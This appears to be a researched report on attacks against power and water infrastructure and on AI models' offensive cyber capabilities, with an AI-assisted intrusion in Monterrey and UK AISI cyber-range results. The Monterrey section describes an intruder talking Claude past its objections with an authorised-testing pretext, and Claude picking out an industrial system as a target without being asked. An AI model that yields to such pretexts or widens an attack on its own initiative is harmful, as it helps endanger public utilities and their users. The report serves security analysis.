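The published investigations all point to Russia, but they name two different groups. CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers used in the attack closely matched those used by a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which is tied to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The group has long been interested in energy companies, but this would be its first publicly known destructive attack.

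ESET, which studied the wiper, attributes it with medium confidence to Sandworm, the military intelligence hackers behind the attacks on Ukraine's grid. It points out that Sandworm often uses wipers, spreads them in a similar way and has targeted Polish energy companies before. Dragos has moderate confidence that the attackers were Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

Both sides could be right, because ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm, having not seen how the attackers first got in. It suggests that another group may have prepared the attack and handed Sandworm the access, as one did in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska noticed some similarities between the wiper and Sandworm's earlier tools but thought them too general to show who wrote it, and could not say whether Sandworm had taken part. ESET also acknowledges that Sandworm has usually kept its operations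 in Poland secret or disguised them as crime, which is evidence against ESET's view.

In July 2026, the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). A month earlier, ESET still stood by its earlier attribution, according to the Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* (2026). The public evidence pointing to the FSB is somewhat stronger, because it covers several stages of the operation, from the first access to the destruction of data. The governments may also have unpublished intelligence.

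What the case shows about capability depends on who carried out the attack. If it was Sandworm, a group with ten years' experience of attacking power grids reached more than 30 sites but failed to cut off any customers. If the FSB's hackers did it alone, this may have been their first attempt at sabotage, and they could do better next time.

### Why customers kept their power and heat

Security software protected the larger heating plant's computers, even though the attackers already had administrator accounts. At the smaller plant, the attackers got past the defences and reached the controllers, but the staff's quick reaction and working backups limited the damage.

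Defences at the wind and solar farms stopped very little. Dragos found that the attackers had got into many of the sites without setting off any alarm, according to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*. The attackers took away the operators' remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating because most industrial equipment carries on in its last state when it loses contact with a control room.

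The grid would probably have kept working even if the farms had stopped generating. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that losing all 30 would not have affected the stability of the Polish system at the time. Dragos warned, according to Zero Day, that losing so much generation at once could disturb the grid's frequency enough to set off cascading failures, as in Spain and Portugal. But Dragos also thought local outages more likely than a national one. CERT Polska's conclusion is more convincing because it concerns these particular farms in the conditions of those days. The comparison with Spain and Portugal is also weak, because the investigation there found that excessive voltage, not frequency, brought down the grid.

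Tonkin attributes the grid's stability to Poland's coal plants, whose heavy generators steady the grid, and to the country's strong connections with its neighbours. He warns that grids with more renewable power would be at higher risk. He may be right, but the attack did not test this, because the farms kept generating power throughout.

The attackers may also not have tried to cut off the power. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at the farms at risk. Dragos could not tell whether they had sent commands to disrupt it, because the sites had kept too few records.

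Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the attackers aimed to cause a nationwide blackout, according to CircleID. Dragos thinks the attack was rushed and opportunistic. It believes the attackers had the skill to do more harm but would have needed much more time, partly to write software for each site, and instead damaged whatever they could reach. The dates recorded in the wiper fit this account. They suggest the attackers built the first version three days before they used it and rebuilt it twice on the day, although such dates can be forged.

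Dragos published its analysis before the attack on the smaller heating plant became public. That attack makes deliberate restraint less likely, because it shows that the attackers were willing to stop a turbine in midwinter when they could. The simplest explanation for why they did not stop the wind and solar farms is that they had not learned enough about them. Even if the attackers wanted a nationwide blackout, CERT Polska's analysis suggests that they could not have caused one through these farms.

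The attack on the smaller plant is the most worrying evidence in this case about how much capability an attacker needs. The attackers stopped the turbine 11 days after their first known search of the communications network, whereas estimates of how long Sandworm prepared its 2015 attack in Ukraine range from about six to 19 months. Stopping a controller takes much less process knowledge than making a plant damage itself. The attackers' knowledge was patchy, and they failed to connect to some of the plant's machinery, probably because they had not studied it well enough.

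This lowers the estimate of the capability needed to stop one poorly protected plant, but not the estimate for causing a lasting shutdown. The plant was soon running again because the turbine was intact and the staff had copies of the control programs.

No one lost service, but Polish officials said that a successful attack could have cut off power to 500,000 people. They may have had the larger heating plant in mind, since CERT Polska gives almost the same number for that plant's heating customers. A day without heat for that many people would be 12 million person-hours without service, three times as many as in the 2015 attack in Ukraine. That figure greatly understates the danger of losing heat in freezing weather.

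## American water systems and a British power plant, July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, seven months after the attack in Poland, intruders attacked a larger set of small targets, locking operators out of controllers at water and wastewater systems in several US states. A few systems lost pressure or told residents to boil their water, but most supplied customers normally. In the same month, a cyberattack reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days.

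### More than 100 systems

CISA counted more than 100 water systems that attackers targeted in July through equipment exposed to the internet. The count, published in late August, was the first federal figure for the campaign, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). It includes systems that had no trouble.

The number of affected states is less official. The FBI had reports from at least seven by 30 July, and the total had reached at least a dozen by 4 August, according to unnamed sources in ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* notes that CISA gave no locations with its figure. Minnesota reported more than 30 of the affected systems, and Michigan reported nine.

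Robert Lee of Dragos said he could not recall another case in which attackers targeted so many sites at once and affected operations (NPR, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). He also knew of victims outside the water sector. But the United States has about 152,000 public water systems (CBS News, *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*), so the attackers targeted roughly one in 1,500.

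The best official source on the effects is a 30 July notice from the FBI and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, titled *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders changed passwords and settings, so staff could no longer monitor some equipment and in some cases could not run it. Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) also reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and warned that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes.

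The largest utility known to have had trouble serves 300,000 people in Clayton County, near Atlanta. A pump station failed overnight, pressure dropped, and the utility told residents to boil their water. It restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

Some later accounts make the campaign sound milder than this. SecureWorld describes it as mostly attempts at reconnaissance and access. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary by Nikita Shah of CSIS, a Washington think tank, says quick responses prevented flooding. The FBI and EPA's notice contradicts both and is the better evidence because it draws on what utilities reported to investigators.

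Very little is public about individual towns. Minnesota has classified all but four of its cases as "nonpublic", according to WNOV (2026). The undisclosed cases were probably less disruptive, because a city that asks residents to save water has to explain why, but nobody outside the investigation can check this.

### Braham and Plymouth

Braham is a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. On the morning of Monday 27 July, an operator at its water plant noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well was not running. Mayor Nate George said the plant had electricity but no working controls (MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026)). At about 9:30 the city announced that the plant was offline "for an unknown reason", and a few hours later it identified the cause as a cyberattack (MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted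 water systems* (2026)).

Staff isolated the affected system, restored it from a backup and had the plant running again within an hour and a half, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. But NPR says they took manual control of the pump and needed a couple of hours. They may have used both methods.

The tower supplied the town while the plant was down. It usually holds enough drinking water for two days, so if it had been full, the attackers would have had to keep the plant down about 32 times as long to cut off the town's water. But the tower was due for refilling when the operator noticed the fault, and the city asked residents to use less water because it held only a "limited quantity", according to StateScoop. How long Braham's remaining water would have lasted is unknown, but it outlasted the outage, and no residents lost service.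 The city has since disconnected the plant from the internet.

In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 outside Minneapolis, the attackers compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage up to where gravity can carry it on. The city lost communication with the sites, disconnected the controllers and ran the equipment manually. Michael Thompson, the public works director, told MPR News that the city planned for such events and that crews "just had to physically go out" and check each site. Plymouth also brought in extra staff. Communications were working again by Tuesday afternoon, about a day after the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Residents kept their service, and the city's main cost was labour.

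The FBI and EPA's notice helps explain why Braham, the smaller city, came closer to losing its water. The harm at each site depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. In Braham, the attackers turned off the well that filled the water tower. Plymouth seems to have lost mainly the ability to remotely monitor equipment that still worked.

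Less is known about the other two Minnesota cities. South St. Paul also had to run its drinking water system by hand. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency to respond faster, and soon afterwards said it had dealt with the immediate threat.

### Who attacked the water systems

By late August the US government had not formally blamed anyone, although President Trump blamed Minnesota's government. The circumstantial case against Iran is fairly strong. The United States and Iran were at war, and on 22 July, five days before Braham's well stopped, CISA (2026) and its partners updated a warning that Iran-affiliated hackers were attacking this kind of controller. After the attacks, intelligence officials said Iran was likely responsible, but their agencies had reached no definitive conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

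The official notices of 30 July do not name a culprit. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agencies also did not connect the activity they described to the attacks in Minnesota.

The main suspect is CyberAv3ngers, a self-described activist group that many analysts link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NPR reported in mid-August that the group had not claimed the attacks, but CSIS reports that it claimed them as a warning to the United States and as retaliation. The claim is only weak evidence because, as Shah notes, Iranian hackers tend to exaggerate what they have done. Investigators have also considered whether somebody imitated Iranian methods to inflame the conflict, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*.

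On 24 August the US Treasury sanctioned five Iranians over alleged cyberattacks on American infrastructure and other targets. Prosecutors had charged four of them the week before in an existing case about Iran's Mabna Institute (Route Fifty's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical infrastructure breaches* (2026)). News coverage of CISA's count, which came out the same week, still described the July campaign as "unofficially attributed" to Iranian hackers (CPO Magazine's *CISA*).

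The culprit's identity matters less for judging capability here than it did in Poland, because many people could have used the same methods. The attackers targeted controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which still had their factory passwords. Contractors often install similar equipment for many utilities, which may have made the method easy to repeat, as at Poland's wind farms. If Iran was responsible, the campaign shows what a state could do with little effort, but it is weak evidence of the most a state could do.

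Analysts disagree about how much preparation the attackers needed. Shah calls the campaign opportunistic and poorly planned, but also writes that it drew on access dating back as far as January 2025. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, says the attacks were "months in the making". Both could be right if the attackers spent those months collecting access rather than studying how any particular plant worked. Sandworm, by contrast, spent its preparation time in Ukraine learning to operate the control systems of three companies.

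### The British power plant

The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August, reporting that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Other newspapers have largely relied on its account, according to SecurityWeek. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk (The Irish Times (2026)). A spokesperson called the generator "tiny" by the standards of a power plant, according to CPO Magazine. The government has not formally attributed the attack (Stan (2026), *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*).

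The government has not disclosed the plant's name or location. It also has not said whether the attackers touched the controls or whether the plant was disconnected as a precaution while staff dealt with a break-in to its office network, according to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told ITPro that, if the reporting is correct, the attackers took over an exposed controller, as they had at the American utilities. He also said the group uses AI-written scripts to search for such controllers.

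How much capability this attack required depends on a missing detail, which is whether the attackers or the staff stopped the plant. If the attackers stopped it through its controls, they did roughly what the intruders did in Braham, though the plant took much longer to recover. If staff stopped it, the case was a smaller version of Colonial Pipeline. *Suspected Iran-Linked Cyberattack Shuts UK Power Generator for Four Days* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that staff worked for four days to restore operations, which is consistent with either explanation.

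The attack's effects make it hard to accept Mueller's claim that it was "a major escalation" from the water campaign. The shutdown had no noticeable effect on Britain's power supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, whereas people in Clayton County had to boil their water. The N-1 criterion also requires a grid to withstand much larger losses than that of a tiny generator.

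A better reason for concern is that Britain increasingly relies on many small generators, some of which are too small for security rules to apply. Martin Riley of the security company Bridewell makes this point in ITPro, and Poland's wind and solar farms had the same weakness. The loss of one generator doesn't show how the grid would cope with losing many at once. The British government took the possibility of further attacks seriously enough to brief the heads of energy companies (Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*).

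### Why many break-ins caused little loss of service

Reaching more than 100 systems took little expertise, but CISA assessed that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld. The arithmetic in the table helps explain how both can be true. None of the outages in it happened as described. The first three rows are based on pessimistic assumptions about real places, and the last is invented for comparison.

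| Hypothetical outage | People | Duration | Person-hours without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, with an empty tower | 1,700 | 1.5 hours | 2,550 |
| 100 towns like Braham, with empty towers | 170,000 | 1.5 hours | 255,000 |
| Everyone served in Clayton County | 300,000 | 6 hours | 1.8 million |
| 100 cities the size of Plymouth | 8 million | 24 hours | 192 million |

The second and fourth rows involve the same number of utilities, but the fourth row's total is about 750 times as large. The fourth total is close to that of a day-long blackout in a region of 10 million people. The second is about a sixteenth of the total for the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which hit three companies. Adding small towns increases the total slowly. It depends far more on how many people each utility serves and how long they go without service.

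Braham never lost water service because its water tower, which works without computers or electricity, gave staff time to find the fault before any customer noticed. Power grids lack this protection, and water systems vary in how much they have. In Clayton County, the failure of one pump station was enough to lower the pressure.

It also helped that the water systems are separate from one another. When Braham's well stopped, the next town's well kept running, because the two do not share a network of pipes that has to stay in balance. The failure did not cascade like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo argues in SecureWorld that the variety of American water systems also limits how far a successful attack on a small utility can threaten the wider public.

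Keeping water systems separate stops a failure from spreading, but it also means that each town has to defend itself, and it leaves thousands of small utilities with nobody who specialises in security. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal" (quoted in ASIS International). Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR that he was "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water.

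Staff made up for much of this. Water operators regularly deal with storms, broken equipment and squirrels that chew through wires, so a pump that stops for no obvious reason is a familiar problem. In Michigan, too, local operators fixed the faults, and the state police said all the systems kept running safely.

Manual operation requires staff, and the July attacks may not have tested its limits. Plymouth had enough workers to visit its 16 sites for about a day. A town with two operators would struggle to do the same for weeks, particularly if neighbouring towns needed help too. CISA's alert mentions "sustained" manual operation, which suggests that some utilities had to keep it up for longer than Plymouth did, but the alert doesn't give a duration.

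The attackers may also not have wanted a long outage. Shah thinks their main aim was to frighten the American public, and a few hours of trouble in a small town was enough to make national news. If so, the campaign is weak evidence about how much harm they could have done with more effort. They would have needed process knowledge of each city's water system to keep many cities without water for days.

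At least one organisation told the FBI that it had found altered control programs at several of its sites, which is one sign that somebody tried to do more than lock operators out. Changing what a controller does takes more process knowledge than changing its password, but the notice does not say whether the alterations had any effect.

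## The Monterrey water utility: an intruder who relied on AI

In January 2026 an intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility for Monterrey, one of Mexico's largest metropolitan areas. The intruder used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, for much of the technical work. Claude pointed the intruder to a system linked to the utility's physical equipment, but every attempt to get into that system failed, and no source reports any interruption to the water supply.

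AI played a smaller part in the Polish attack a few weeks earlier, and CERT Polska had to infer that part from the code. In Monterrey, investigators recovered the intruder's working files, so they could see much more directly what the models had contributed.

### A campaign to steal identities

Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the main account of the intrusion, describes the utility as one of many victims in a campaign against Mexican government organisations from December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 of these organisations besides the utility, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* counts nine agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the stolen documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.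 Among the alleged victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no break-in, and the state government of Jalisco denied having had one. The water utility did not immediately comment.

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign while searching for traces that hackers leave online. It found publicly accessible material, including long conversations between the intruder and Claude. Gambit then asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, most of them attack programs that AI had written.

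Nobody has identified the intruder, and accounts differ on whether it was one person or a few. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and Gambit does not believe a foreign government was involved. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the intruder consistently used Spanish.

The intruder seems to have wanted to collect the identities of government employees, and access to water pumps would not obviously have helped with that. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Claims Journal that the intruder asked Claude where else to find more of them, which suggests that some of the targets were improvised.

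### Planning, programming and sorting data

Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the software for it, and revised that software when something didn't work. The GPT models sorted the data that came back and turned it into structured text in Spanish. Claude wrote the entire main program, which grew to 17,000 lines as Claude added to it. Another program, for controlling hacked computers remotely, went from a basic version to a finished one within two days. Dragos judges that AI reduced days or weeks of this kind of programming to hours.

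Dragos traced the methods to publicly available techniques. It considers the speed at which the models applied them more significant than the methods' sophistication.

A person was still in charge of the attack. Simpson said the AI produced thousands of reports on which targets "the human operator" should attack next. The intruder also had to get past Claude's objections. According to Claims Journal, the intruder said they were taking part in an authorised search for security flaws, and Claude replied that an authorised tester has no reason to hide what they are doing. The intruder changed approach and Claude went along, although it still refused some later requests.

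Anthropic and OpenAI have banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also said that its tools had refused the misuse attempts it had identified. This is hard to reconcile with Dragos' finding that GPT models processed the stolen data, unless OpenAI meant only openly malicious requests. A request to sort a large file of records looks much the same whether or not the records are stolen.

Dragos found no sign that the intruder had meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but the intruder was not necessarily a beginner. Claude objected because the intruder had asked it to delete records of the activity, and that request shows at least some idea of how investigators work.

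### The industrial system and the failed logins

Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about it. On one server Claude found software that passes data between the operational and office networks and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The intruder had not asked Claude to look for such software. Claude recognised what it was for, rated it as valuable because it belonged to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the intruder entering the office network, and that a person working by hand would usually need considerably longer.

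Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. According to SecurityWeek, both rounds of automated attempts failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached any control system or learned anything about how the plant was running.

| Stage | Who or what supplied it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the office network | The intruder, working with the models | Achieved |
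| Recognising a link to physical equipment | Claude, without being asked | Achieved within hours |
| Access to that system | Claude's login attempts | Failed |
| Understanding how the city's water supply would respond | Nobody | Not reached |

Dragos does not explain why the logins failed. Most likely the utility had set a password that Claude couldn't guess. If so, the utility blocked the logins with a basic precaution that many of the Polish wind and solar farms had neglected.

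OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* (2026), which summarises a trade magazine's article, makes the login screen sound like a stronger barrier than the evidence supports when it says the campaign hit a "brick wall" there. The intruder wanted personal data, came across the industrial system by accident and gave up after two rounds. Somebody who had come for the water system might have kept trying, and could have searched the rest of the office network for a way in.

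Even with a successful login, the intruder might not have been able to cut off anyone's water. That would have depended on what the software allowed users to do and, as in Braham, on how much water was already in storage.

### The American advisory of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write tools against Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), states that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write tools that work on industrial systems. The agencies think the attackers are probably doing long-term reconnaissance to develop their abilities and prepare for later disruption. They do not attribute the activity to any group or country.

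Unlike Claude's user in Monterrey, who reached an industrial system by chance, the attackers in the advisory chose industrial controllers as their target and used AI to learn how to attack them. The agencies have no product to sell. But they publish no figures for how much expertise or time AI saves, so outsiders cannot check the word "dramatically". They also describe preparation rather than any disruption that has already happened.

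Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, suggests that the attacks described in the advisory extend the July campaign against water utilities to other industries. That may be right, but it remains a guess because the attackers are unnamed.

Greig also quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems. Proctor says that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time", and that the activity in the advisory is the first half of an operation whose second half takes little effort. His second claim holds for some attacks. In Minnesota and at the smaller Polish heating plant, the attackers could easily stop a controller once they had reached it. But for anything beyond a short stoppage, the second half has been harder than the first. By Maschmeyer's count, Sandworm spent far longer learning to use the Ukrainian control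 systems than reaching them, and Triton's makers caused only accidental shutdowns, even though they controlled the safety system.

An experiment published two weeks after the advisory gives some idea of what such tools cost to write. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that researchers used Claude to adapt an existing attack to a different controller and ended up disabling the device. A state could easily afford a few hundred dollars, but a tool written this quickly may not do what its maker wanted.

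### Which knowledge AI replaced

The evidence is strongest for ordinary computer skills. The Monterrey intruder used AI to write and fix, in hours, code that would have taken a programmer days or weeks. Attackers have also used AI this way against targets other than utilities. Claims Journal cites Amazon researchers who found that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network, in dozens of countries.

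The models also supplied some fairly shallow industrial knowledge. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" and found the industrial equipment in it. Claude was looking at a commercial product with published documentation, so a person who knew nothing about water utilities could have searched for its name online and learned roughly what it was for. But they would first have had to notice it among everything else on the network and think it worth looking up, and Claude saved the intruder that step.

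Saving that step could matter a great deal across many intrusions. Dragos argues that far more hackers work on office networks than on industrial ones, and that AI can now steer the larger group towards equipment it would previously have overlooked. Suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities, 20 of them know enough to look for a way into the controls, and one attempt in 20 succeeds, giving one successful intrusion a year. If AI points out the controls to all 1,000 and a tenth of them try, there will be 100 attempts and five successes, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. These numbers are invented, and the result depends mainly on how many data thieves and extortionists would have a use for access to a pumping station. The Monterrey intruder let Claude try but wasn't interested enough to persist.

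In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, likewise expects more attackers to become capable of targeting OT, but says that attacks using AI are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. Security specialists interviewed in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) say that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT often used to put hackers off, and that powerful new models are dramatically lowering that barrier.

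Neither the Monterrey case nor the advisory shows AI supplying process knowledge. In Monterrey, Claude never got far enough to need it. It had no measurements from the utility's pumps and no view of its control screens, and nobody asked it what would happen if a given valve closed. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a model could have worked out how the plant would respond. It does show that an intruder with no industrial training can now reach the point where process knowledge is the obstacle.

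The models have also changed since the intrusion. The intruder used models available around the start of 2026, including one that Live Science identifies as GPT-4.1, which was already old. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that newer models did this in a laboratory test. The Monterrey case is therefore better evidence of what AI added to an attack in early 2026 than of what it would add now.

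The Monterrey case is little evidence of what aims a model might have. Claude was working towards its user's goal when it singled out the industrial system as a target, and the user could have ignored its suggestion. But a model that can identify a control system its user hasn't mentioned could also do so for its own purposes, without a human to supply the aim. At Monterrey, a misaligned AI would then have faced the same login page, unless its owner had already given it the password.

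### Missing cases and interested parties

A story in which AI leads ordinary hackers to industrial networks is good for Dragos' business, and the company's promotional material is bolder than its analysis. A page offering the full report advertises "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", in which an AI "autonomously" identified and targeted control systems. But Dragos says in its article that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that it does not see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. The cautious statements are more credible because they work against the company's commercial interest. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding the day it published its first findings.

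The bigger difficulty is that the public record is a skewed sample. Investigators know so much about Monterrey because the intruder left conversations with an AI where anyone could find them. A more careful attacker would not have done so, and may also have been better at the attack. The cases that reveal how attackers use AI therefore probably include a disproportionate number of failures, which would make AI look less dangerous than it is. But many failed attempts never come to light, particularly at utilities that don't monitor their networks, and counting those would make AI look less effective.

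The victim of a successful attack also has trouble telling how much AI contributed. An operator whose pump has stopped can find out that somebody changed a controller's settings, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote the program that did it. No published investigation has traced a loss of power, water or fuel to AI. But many attackers now use AI to write their software, so it may already have contributed to such a loss without anyone being able to show it. A long regional outage caused with AI's help would be much harder to miss, and there is no sign of one.

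## AI models tested on simulated networks

Investigators could study the Monterrey intrusion in detail only because the intruder left files in public view. Tests of AI models give a less skewed sample, because the testers set the conditions and record failures as well as successes. Many tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI models practise attack or defence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government's technology department, has published some of the most detailed results. Between April and December 2026, the best models it tested went from sometimes taking over a weakly defended company network to taking over a well-defended one every time. There is much less evidence about attacks on industrial equipment.

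### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 computers, according to AISI. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected database. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether it could break in from outside.

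Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found that the best models of early 2026 completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview also failed to complete the attack in April. It got stuck on the parts that simulate ordinary IT, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

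| Range | Model | Reported | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
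| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones may be partly luck. With so few attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could plausibly succeed 3 times.

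When an attack has many steps, a small improvement on each step can also greatly increase how often a model completes the whole attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model that got each step right 96.3 per cent of the time would finish the chain in 30 per cent of attempts, and one that got each step right 98.4 per cent of the time would finish in 60 per cent. A model that never finishes may therefore be close to finishing often, so a low score on a range is weak evidence that scores will still be low a few months later.

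AISI has also tried a smoother measure of progress, based on how long human experts need to do the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a new trend.

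The completions of Cooling Tower are the most relevant results for infrastructure, because the model had to get through both the IT and the industrial parts of the simulation. They are still limited evidence that the model understood the industrial process. The scores count completed attempts regardless of method, so a model that worked out how the plant behaves would score the same as one that found a shortcut the simulation's builders did not intend.

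### Zero Energy, a hardened company network

Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company network, not a power plant. The earlier range, The Last Ones, had a weak path that its builders planted for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

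OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that it could nearly complete The Last Ones. Luck cannot explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. However, the perfect score does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, because a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about one chance in twenty of solving all 12.

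Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All three cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

According to AISI, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones were not good enough, which it had not seen on its ranges before. This is an important difference from Monterrey, where the AI models mostly applied publicly known techniques quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

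The test was easier than a real attack on a similar network because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

The safeguards matter a great deal for misuse. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusing users' requests doesn't protect against a model pursuing its own aims. For a misaligned AI, the results without safeguards are a better guide, although outside monitoring could still catch it.

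Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The Decoder reported that the best open models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. A long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the gap stays the same, an open model will be able to solve Zero Energy by mid-2027, though a gap measured on an easy range may not hold on a hard one.

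The extra starting access is harder to judge. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error alone did not make the network easy to attack, but it could still have saved the other two models the hardest part. An outside attacker would have to get that access, but an AI that the owner had installed might already have it.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice seems right even after allowing for the easier conditions. In Monterrey, Claude never got past the login page of the industrial system. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have been better at finding another way in through the office network, which is the layer that protects the controls at many utilities. Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, so the results don't show what a model could do once it reached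 those controls.

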